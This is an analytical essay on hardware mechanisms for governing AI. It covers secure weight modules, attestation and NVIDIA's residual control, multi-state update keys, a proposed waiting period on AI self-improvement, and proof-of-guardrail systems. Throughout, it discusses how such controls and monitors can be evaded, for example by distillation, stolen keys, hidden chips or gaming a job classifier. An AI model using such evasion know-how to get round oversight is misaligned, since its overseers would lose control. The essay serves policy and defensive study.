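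Self-destruction also gives attackers a way to disable hardware. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who deliberately sets off a tamper alarm might shut down a heart monitor or a satellite at a critical moment. In a data centre, a technician with a grudge could disable expensive chips that their owner was using lawfully.

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key on request but never release it. A secure weight module would protect an AI model's weights in the same way, taking in prompts and returning answers while keeping the weights inside.

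Protecting model weights is much harder than protecting a key, because the module has to contain effectively a full GPU. In the proposed design, the weights sit in a store that can be written only once, separate from the memory for prompts and answers. Fixed connections carry the weights to the circuits that need them, and the chip has no general-purpose instruction that an attacker could use to send them anywhere else. A separate monitor raises a fault if the chip does anything unexpected. The module has no operating system and no drivers, so an attacker has far fewer places to look for a flaw. Its simplicity might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has a given security property.

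The model's answers can still leak what it has learned. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the module can send out at most 10 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights would take about three years, even if every byte of output were a stolen piece of them. But a competitor may not need the weights, because it can ask the model many questions and train a new one on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem. Possible defences include returning less detailed answers, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but some of these defences would also make the product worse for honest customers.

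The complete module is probably several years from production. Its designers hope to keep the loss of performance below 10 per cent, but they still need a specification for resisting attacks by states. The existing US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly cover such attackers. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes an even more radical approach, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. That would tie the model to a physical object, but nobody could ever update the model on that chip.

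### Designs that only need to reveal tampering

The hardware may not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material. Breaking the chip should cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying the rule, while an attack by a state need only leave traces that an inspector can find later.

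This lower standard works much better for some rules than for others. If opening a chip and disabling its protection costs $100,000, a lab that needs 10,000 chips to exceed a limit on training must spend $1 billion. It also leaves 10,000 altered chips for inspectors to find. If the lab has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

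A thief who wants the weights may need to open only one chip, which would cost $100,000. The same inspection would then have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the altered chip, and finding it would not bring the weights back. Tamper evidence therefore works far better for enforcing limits on the quantity of computing than for protecting secrets.

The favourable case also assumes that the attacker has to pay again for every chip. A stolen signing key, or one software flaw that worked on all 10,000 chips, would remove most of that cost. Oesch and colleagues treat stolen signing keys and compromised supply chains as separate scenarios that need other defences.

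One suggestion for protecting secrets is to plan for the possibility that an attacker will succeed. A developer could put a different hidden fingerprint in each device's copy of the model and use it to trace a leaked copy to its source. The fingerprint would mainly be useful as evidence in a lawsuit or investigation, and would not stop a thief from using the model privately.

Designs of this kind complement the law, because they no longer rest on the claim that the holder cannot break the rule.

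### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some have more than one readiness rating because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Ansari's rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising AI workloads in cooperative data centres; power readings; trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud access controls; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
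| Near-term | Recognising disguised AI workloads; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking by software; chip registries | Attestation with commercial enclaves | External limits on networking; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | Enclave attestation of AI workloads; proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG claims; attestation that resists states | Off-switches in the chip; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
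| Speculative | None | Cryptographic control of training runs by several parties | Networking limits in the chip; remote disabling that states would accept politically |

Ansari identifies six mechanisms as the core of a system for verifying a treaty. Four still need research: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG claims and off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, require nothing new inside the chip. A treaty might also use cryptographic control by several parties, though nobody has built a prototype of it. Under this system, a large training run could start only after each government had signed its approval.

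The delay matters because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. Counting from April 2026, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing could spread too widely for anyone to insist on the mechanisms.

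The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have disclosed. One rating already looks harsh, because Ansari called the lack of support for multiple GPUs the central limitation of NVIDIA's enclaves, and the company now offers a protected domain of 72 GPUs. However, frontier training runs can use thousands of GPUs, and a larger enclave adds no protection against an owner with physical access.

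### Keys that nobody can replace

Even if the enclosure were perfect, the guarantee would still depend on mathematics. Allen and colleagues write that a trusted computer's certificate is almost impossible to forge "under standard cryptographic assumptions". One such assumption is that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key in a reasonable time.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms chosen by the US standards agency NIST to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Three days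 earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft had supported the US government's call for a faster move.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips use. The announcement is not evidence that anyone has broken attestation, but it does show why governance hardware needs a way to change its cryptography, which is much harder to do on a chip than on a website.

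A website operator can change algorithms by installing new software and obtaining a new certificate, but on a GPU such as the H100, nobody can rewrite the secret in the silicon or the read-only startup code after the chip leaves the factory. The manufacturer can release firmware that uses a newer algorithm, but the chip will still use the old one to check whether that firmware is genuine. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that replacing an outdated algorithm of this kind can mean replacing the hardware.

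In Petrie's off-switch, for example, each of the thousands of blocks has a public key wired into read-only memory and a small circuit that checks one type of signature. If mathematicians broke that type, anyone who worked out the licensing authority's private key could issue valid licences for every chip without opening any of them. The $100,000 cost per chip in the earlier example would fall to almost nothing. Governments can amend a treaty that relies on an outdated algorithm, but the chips' owners would have to buy new ones. A designer could reduce the risk by building in a second, unrelated algorithm from the start, but this would take up more of the chip and would not help with chips already in use.

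## Who can change the rule after the chip is sold

Anyone who can update a chip's cryptography after it is sold may also be able to update the rule the chip enforces. The second premise of the substitution argument is that nobody can change the mechanism outside the agreed procedure. Testing this premise requires finding out who holds residual control, meaning the power to change, suspend or revoke a hardware rule after the chip is in use.

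Someone can retain control of a chip after it is sold without being able to send it a shutdown command. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it, so he could block that command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to make it depend on a licence that expires. Whoever issues the renewals can then stop the chip by not renewing its licence. Similarly, if a chip needs replies from a landmark server to confirm its location, the people who run the server can disable the chip by not replying.

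### How NVIDIA can turn a pass into a fail

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation, which supply the approved hashes, check certificates and issue a pass or fail. It keeps the approved hashes, which it calls reference values, in a central repository outside customers' own systems, so an intruder in those systems cannot alter them. But customers also have no say in which hashes NVIDIA approves.

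In the earlier example, an American developer's encrypted model runs on a host's machines abroad. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate for one of the host's GPUs, the GPU fails the check, and the developer's server withholds the decryption key the next time the host starts the model. The GPU can no longer run that model, but it can still do other work. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose GPU certificate has been revoked stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind a driver's reference values, the user has to switch to another version of the driver.

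NVIDIA could also loosen the rule. Suppose it signed new firmware that let an administrator read the GPU's memory, and published the matching hashes. The developer's verifier would download the hashes, find that they matched the firmware, and return a pass. The developer could protect itself by accepting only firmware versions it had already examined, but its server would then reject each security fix until somebody had examined it.

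Using another company's verifier removes only part of the dependence on the chipmaker. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs, but it still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA (2026) does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips in some of its equipment.

A repair by NVIDIA has already caused honest owners' chips to fail attestation. The company permanently switched off faulty memory channels in certain Hopper GPUs, which changed the measurements that attestation checks. Older drivers did not recognise the new measurements, so the repaired GPUs could fail. NVIDIA told customers that these failures were not a security vulnerability and that a newer driver would fix them. If the approved values had been permanent, the repaired chips would have kept failing. If the chips had needed to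 pass attestation to run, their owners could not have used them until the new driver arrived.

NVIDIA has also changed access to the services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an account and an access key, and that it would slow down requests made without a key. Customers who had bought a GPU before then needed NVIDIA's permission to check it at full speed, even though their hardware had not changed.

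### What NVIDIA's contract promises

A cloud company may store copies of attestation results, certificate data and reference values so that it does not have to contact NVIDIA for every check. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate on Monday and the cloud company next refreshes its copies on Friday, customers could see a pass during those four days for a chip that NVIDIA no longer vouches for. The signature on a stored result shows who issued it, but not whether the issuer has since withdrawn its approval.

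NVIDIA deals with this gap by contract. Its *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (2026) require companies that store NVIDIA's results to tell their customers promptly about any revocation and explain how to fix any security problem. These companies may not alter results they present as NVIDIA's or stop customers from going to NVIDIA directly. So a customer's protection against an out-of-date pass depends partly on a legal commitment by the cloud company.

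The contract can change too. The November 2025 version (NVIDIA, 2025) required companies to refresh stored results at least every 24 hours or tell customers the results were stale. The 2026 terms dropped this limit and instead require companies to publish how often they refresh. A company can now refresh once a week if it discloses the interval and passes on revocations promptly.

The terms also let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect a customer's records, normally no more than once a year. The customer must keep these records for at least three years after the subscription ends. Much of the clause concerns payment. A customer who has underpaid owes interest, and one who has underpaid by more than 5 per cent also pays for the audit. But the auditor may also check compliance with the rest of the agreement, including the duty to pass on revocations. Customers have no matching right to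 audit NVIDIA's choice of reference values or its decisions to revoke.

Another clause requires customers to give NVIDIA the information needed for security measures that meet standard industry practice. In the same clause, both parties recognise that "no technology is absolutely secure", so a customer whose secrets leaked would struggle to argue that NVIDIA had promised to make the leak impossible. Under the general licence agreement behind these terms, NVIDIA does not warrant that it will correct defects, and it limits most damages to what it received for the product in the previous 12 months (NVIDIA, 2026). Developers who use the attestation services free for research have even less protection, because NVIDIA provides the services "as is", without a service guarantee, and forbids their use in production (NVIDIA, 2025).

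The licence agreement contains one promise that bears directly on residual control. NVIDIA warrants that, to its knowledge, its business software contains no malicious code at delivery, including "disabling code" that would make the product unusable. But the warranty does not stop NVIDIA from later revoking a certificate, and a customer who proves a breach can get only a repair, a replacement or a refund.

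### Which government can give NVIDIA orders

The United States has the strongest legal hold over NVIDIA. The company is based in Santa Clara, California. US and Delaware law govern its licence agreement, and disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County. NVIDIA may end the agreement with written notice if it reasonably judges that the law requires it to. It also owes no damages for a failure caused by "acts of government" that it could not reasonably have avoided.

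Suppose the US government ordered NVIDIA to stop providing attestation to a data centre in another country. Its owner would probably have to sue in California, under a contract that excuses NVIDIA for the loss and caps damages. Even if the owner had bought the chips outright, it would have little legal protection against losing the services that make their attestation useful.

The US government can also influence NVIDIA without a court order. *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected NVIDIA to accept strict conditions on selling its H200 chips to China. NVIDIA had resisted some of them, including requirements to check its customers' identities. A future export licence could include a condition on attestation, such as requiring NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of chips that inspectors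 could not find. If NVIDIA refused, it would lose the sale.

Another government could threaten NVIDIA's business in its country or give orders to a data centre there. Courts have also ordered companies to hand over private keys, and anyone who has a signing key can use it without the company's cooperation. An order to change a product works only if the supplier can still access the product, an issue that arose over deployed models in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

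### Dividing control among several governments

FlexHEG's designers want to avoid leaving the power to change a chip's rules with one company or one country. Petrie and colleagues describe a range of possible controllers, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An owner who sets the rules can use the chip to prove things to others, but a rule he can remove at will does not restrain him. He can instead make a binding commitment for a fixed period, or accept rules from one government or several.

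An ordinary phone accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering part of the same study, extends this idea so that several governments could share control. Each of *n* parties has its own private key. The chip hashes the proposed update, checks the parties' signatures and installs the update only if at least *k* of them are valid.

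Aarne and Petrie suggest a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the chip during assembly. All of them have to sign a new rule. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, and a chip without a current update locks down, so owners can't keep an old rule they prefer. If the approvers cannot agree on a new rule, a majority can extend the existing one.

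Because new rules need unanimous approval and old ones expire, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign anything. The power to extend a rule is meant to prevent this, but it creates a new opportunity to cheat. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver that has just agreed to a stricter rule could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in its own data centres, because the chips there cannot detect that a newer rule exists. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could refuse to extend until the third gave them what they wanted.

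To illustrate the trade-off in choosing *k*, suppose each of three governments has a 90 per cent chance of signing an urgent fix in time and a 10 per cent chance of losing its key to the same thief. These figures are invented, and the example assumes the governments are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that the fix goes through | Chance that the thief can forge an update |
|---|---|---|
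| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against forgery, but more than a quarter of urgent fixes would fail. The government least worried about a risk could also block any rule against it. Aarne and Petrie expect this problem to grow with the number of approvers.

If an update doesn't need every signature, a majority could impose one on a minority. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state needs four votes to block a rule. If it lacks them, the others could approve a rule that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses. A hostile majority might even use an update to change how the chip accepts later updates, removing the minority's keys. For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

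Ansari notes that researchers have proposed shared control over remote disabling but have not designed it in detail. Gomes wants any shutdown to require authorisation from several countries, because a single controller might use it to suppress commercial competitors or punish political opponents. He cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Dividing the keys that authorise a shutdown among governments would not be enough to reassure them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that outsiders would need to investigate the chip's design, its manufacture and how the keys were installed. If the factory had secretly added an extra key that works on its own, requiring three governments to approve a shutdown would give little protection.

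### A rule that cannot be corrected

Designers can limit the controllers' power by making part of the rule permanent. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset" to which a chip would revert when its current rules expired. This baseline would always allow some uses, such as small computations or models that the authorities had already approved as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chips were in use. A model with permanent approval might also prove dangerous years later.

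Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners would not have to fear a stricter rule, but nobody could force them to install a fix if the original firmware failed to block something it should have.

A rule can be corrected only if somebody is able to change it, but it is then only as firm as the law that binds that person. A quorum makes it harder for one government to act alone, but what the governments may do together still depends on their commitments to one another and to their citizens. Aarne and Petrie accept this and suggest that, to prevent abuse, states promise to use the system only against genuine threats to international security and write protections into national laws or even constitutions.

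### Tornado Cash and code without a controller

The Tornado Cash cases show how American law has treated designers who gave up control. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency "mixer", which pools many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change the contracts that held the pools. In 2022, after North Korean hackers had used the service, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with it.

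A group of Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law allowed OFAC to block foreigners' "property". In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the court held that the immutable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. Even their creators could not change them or stop anyone from using them. The ruling did not protect contracts that somebody could still change, and the court left Congress to decide whether the law should cover immutable code. OFAC lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

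The criminal case against one of the developers, Roman Storm, continued. Prosecutors had charged him and a co-founder, Roman Semenov, in 2023, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm. Storm faced three conspiracy charges, for money laundering, evading sanctions and operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) saw the trial as a test of whether developers are criminally liable for what other people do with their software. The prosecutors pointed to the parts of the service that the founders still ran, including the website through which many people used the pools.

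On 6 August 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. In *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds.

Storm then asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that his lawyers argued at a hearing in April 2026 that Tornado Cash was legal, and that the judge put off her decision. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two unresolved charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had still not ruled on the acquittal. Congress may also change the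 law. A bipartisan bill proposed in February 2026 would protect software developers from this kind of prosecution, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

Giving up control helped free the code from sanctions, but it did not spare Storm a trial. The appeals court had to decide whether the code counted as property, while the jury had to decide whether Storm had committed a crime. The outcome for developers is still uncertain, because Storm may still win an acquittal and the jury did not have to explain its verdict.

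The appeals court's reasoning would be less help to a chip designer who destroyed the update keys. A chip is ordinary property. Its owner can keep others from using it, which no one can do with an immutable smart contract, and a government can seize it or stop it at the border. The designer's company would probably also keep running other parts of the system, such as the servers that issue certificates or renew licences. Prosecutors could point to these, as with the Tornado Cash website, and a court could order the company to change them.

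The company could shut down those servers as well, if it designed the chips to work without them. But then nobody could revoke a stolen key or approve a repaired chip. The people who built Tornado Cash could not keep North Korean hackers out of its immutable pools. If a chip's permanent rule had a loophole, the chip's designers could not close it either, even if the lab that had promised to obey the rule was using it.

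## Whether a chip can enforce the promise that was made

The third premise of the substitution argument is that the rule on the chip is the rule the parties promised, with no gap between what they meant to forbid and what the rule forbids. Such a gap is a loophole, and it can make the premise false even if nobody can break the chip or change its rules.

A chip can check only what it can measure, such as the number of operations performed, the number of chips connected together, the delay on a signal, the date on a licence or the hash of a program. Promises often use words like "reasonable", "safe" and "lawful", so somebody has to choose measurable stand-ins. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a stand-in for a model powerful enough to be dangerous. Ansari notes that the threshold stays fixed while the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and cites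 a recommendation to raise it tenfold, to 10²⁶. If that growth continued, the computing used would also increase tenfold in about 20 months.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" a rule and "do not drive at an excessive speed" a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. Legislators decide what a rule means before anyone drives, while a court decides what a standard means after looking at what a particular driver did. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, so they are usually better when the same situation will come up thousands of times.

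Any rule will forbid some harmless acts and allow some dangerous ones. A speed limit of 55 mph stops a doctor from hurrying to a patient on an empty road, and it lets someone else drive at 54 in thick fog. Similarly, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model could block a harmless weather model while allowing a small, dangerous model distilled from a larger one. Lowering the limit would catch more dangerous models but also block more harmless ones.

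These errors add up quickly when most activity is innocent. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Suppose a classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction, and a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden. The classifier flags 95 of the forbidden jobs and 495 of the permitted ones, so about five in every six flagged jobs are innocent. A chip that acted on the classifier's output would stop all 590, whereas an investigator could look into them before anyone paid a fine.

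Legal drafters often qualify a number with a standard. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which a testing period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for "most systemic risks". Developers can plan around the 20 days, and a regulator can still argue that an unusual risk needs more. A chip could count the days, but a person would have to decide which risks were unusual.

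### A 60-to-90-day wait, word by word

A proposal from November 2026 shows how much of a real promise a machine could check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. According to the passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

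Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, and the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei calls the measure an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

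Suppose Congress made the 60-day wait mandatory, and a company offered to comply through hardware alone. The company would encrypt each new model's weights, and an auditor's server would withhold the key needed for ordinary use until the wait ended.

| Words of the promise | What a machine could check | What a person would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | The date on a signed licence | When the clock starts |
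| "a frontier model" | Whether a model's hash is on a list | Which models belong on the list |
| "significantly greater capabilities" | A score on a fixed set of tests | Which tests matter, and how large a gain is significant |
| "use" | Whether the server has released the key | Whether using the model's answers counts as using the model |
| "to enhance the capabilities of future models" | Which program a job runs, and on which data | What the work is for |

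The clock is the easiest part to enforce, but it needs a starting point. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a developer file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor. Nobody could then use that checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days had passed. A machine could enforce this exactly, but a developer who fixed a small fault shortly before the wait ended would have a model with a new hash and would have to start again. The post also considers starting the clock from any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one. This would avoid the restart, but somebody would have to judge similarity.

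The phrase "significantly greater" leaves a different loophole. A developer could release 20 models in a row, each only 3 per cent better than the one before, and say that none was a significant advance, even though the total improvement would be 81 per cent. annawang closes this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. However, this part of the design still depends on a legal sanction, because the developer makes the initial claim about whether a model is covered and would face a penalty if that claim turned out to be wrong.

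Terms about the purpose of a computation are the hardest for a chip to enforce. An engineer might use the new model to find a bug in the company's training software. Fixing it could make the next model both safer and more capable, and the chips would perform the same operations whichever result the engineer wanted. Dean and Larsen face this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains through work the limit doesn't cover.

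Dean and Larsen's method relies on people as well as software. Companies log every job, AI models and staff classify the jobs, and an outside auditor checks the results. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra safeguards the error could stay at about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, that would equal the work of 6,000 GPUs. They also want companies to publish the figures in a form that carries real liability for misreporting.

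A company might also evade the wait without running the restricted model on its own research machines. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to check whether models serving customers were secretly doing AI research for the company, and whether the company was using another company's models to do it. They would also have to account for all of the company's chips, since it could do the forbidden work on hidden ones.

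Even perfect enforcement might achieve less than Amodei hopes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay for gaining "an extra year or two". The estimates depend heavily on the forecasting model, but they show how a company could observe the waiting period exactly while the public gained much less time than it was meant to provide.

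### Proving that a safeguard ran

An AI classifier might be able to apply a standard that a simple counter cannot. It could read each job's code and logs and label the job as safety or capabilities research, while an enclave proved that the company had used the approved classifier rather than a more lenient one.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose someone asks an agent on a messaging app for financial advice. The agent's developer says that a program called a guardrail screens everything the agent sends. The user cannot check whether this is true, and the developer does not want to publish the agent's instructions.

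In the researchers' design, the developer puts the guardrail inside a public "wrapper" program and loads it into an enclave, which records the wrapper's hash. The developer then loads the private agent, whose inputs and outputs all pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the enclave can sign a document containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the question and answer. The user computes the expected wrapper hash from the published code and checks it, along with the question and answer, against the document, without seeing the agent's instructions.

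Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The check detected every change. The guardrails and the agent's answers took 25 to 38 per cent longer inside the enclave. Signing took about 100 milliseconds, and checking the signature took 5. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent, but still only about $140 a month.

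The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. A user could therefore receive a valid proof that the guardrail had checked and passed an answer, even though the answer was dangerous. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer could also experiment until the agent's misleading answers passed. In the tests, the guardrail's AI model also ran on an outside service. The enclave could prove that the wrapper had called this service, but the user still had to trust the service's answer.

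Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users accept proofs only for "best-practice" guardrails, and expect researchers and the wider community to work out which qualify. "Best practice" is a standard that still requires human judgement, but people can judge a guardrail once even if thousands of agents use it. The proof is also good evidence against a developer who advertises a guardrail but does not run it.

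The same limits would apply to the 60-day wait. A signed record could show that an approved classifier had labelled a job as safety research. The job might still make the next model more capable, especially if the company had practised rewording its job descriptions until the classifier passed them.

### What happened to copy protection

Film and software companies have already tried to enforce legal rights with technical locks. In the late 1990s, studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. They also relied on the law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, made it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, or to sell tools for doing so.

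In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which a Norwegian teenager had helped to write, made DVDs easy to decrypt, and the studios sued people who had posted it online. The federal trial court in Manhattan rejected the defence that such weak encryption could not "effectively" control access, so the law still protected the encryption after it had been broken. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the trial court's order against distributing the program.

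Section 1201 shows that technical locks can need legal support. Three later decisions show that companies could not use locks or conditions of sale to create whatever rights they liked.

Chamberlain made garage-door openers that responded to a constantly changing code, and Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain claimed under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that the remote gave people unauthorised access to the copyrighted software in its openers. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink, holding that section 1201 created a new kind of liability but no new property right. Chamberlain therefore had to show a reasonable relationship between the access and the protection of copyright. Chamberlain could not do so because customers who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software.

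An AI chip's owner who bypassed a limit on operations to train his own model would have a similar defence, because the limit would protect the public from dangerous models, which is not a purpose of copyright law. But the court did not decide what would happen if a contract forbade customers from bypassing the lock, and AI chips come with long contracts. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to require a link to copyright infringement. A chipmaker suing there might win if its lock controlled access to copyrighted firmware.

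***Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004).** Lexmark's printers worked only with toner cartridges whose chips completed a secret exchange of codes. Static Control sold a chip that imitated the exchange so other companies could refill the cartridges. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction against Static Control. It held that the exchange did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought a printer could read that software directly from its memory. It also found that copyright probably did not cover a second program, stored on the cartridge.

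A lock that stops an owner from running a program but leaves the code readable would have the same weakness. Enclave-protected weights are better placed because the owner cannot read them any other way. Section 1201 would still protect the weights only if they were a copyrighted work, which is uncertain because an automated training process produces them.

***Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017).** Lexmark sold discounted cartridges to customers who agreed to use them once and not pass them on. A chip in each cartridge blocked refilling, but other companies bypassed it. Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for infringing its patents. The Supreme Court held that when a patent owner sells an item, it gives up all its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it tries to impose and wherever the sale takes place. Lexmark might still have been able to enforce its contracts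 against its own customers.

So if a chipmaker sold chips on the condition that nobody use them for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, it could sue the first buyer for breach of contract, but it could not use its patents against a company that bought the chips second-hand and ignored the condition. The decision concerns only patents. It does not prevent a government from writing an export rule that binds later owners, and it does not require a chipmaker to keep supplying attestation services to them.

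All three cases concerned locks that companies chose for commercial reasons. If Congress required a lock on AI chips and made tampering a crime, a court would apply the new statute, and these precedents would matter much less. The hardware would then have a clear legal basis, but it would depend on another law.

In these cases, Skylink and Static Control had already got past the locks, so the courts only had to decide whether to punish or stop them. If Skylink's engineers had failed, a ruling in Skylink's favour would not have opened any garage doors. Likewise, if a chip really were unbreakable, its owner could have a legal right to use it but no practical way to do so.

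### Exceptions, appeals, compensation and amendments

Section 1201 has exceptions, and the Librarian of Congress considers new ones every three years. Since 2010, one exception has allowed university teachers to break DVD encryption to use short clips, which partly answers Lessig's worry about copy protection in the classroom. However, it does not allow anyone to sell teachers the software they need, so they have to find their own way to break the encryption.

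A governance chip would need exceptions that its designers could build in advance. annawang's proposal includes one for emergencies. If a model is already causing damage and a developer has just trained a corrected model that could counter it, the auditor may authorise early use of that one checkpoint, for that incident only. A standards or legislative body then confirms or cancels the permission. A machine could check the auditor's signature, but the auditor would have to decide whether there was an emergency.

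An appeal gives a company the chance to show that a decision was wrong. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Suppose an agency wrongly classified a minor update as a major new model. The company could ask a court to suspend the decision while it heard the case. If an auditor's server were withholding the key, a court victory would not help until somebody made the server release it. If the lock were fixed and there were no auditor, nobody could carry out the court's order in time.

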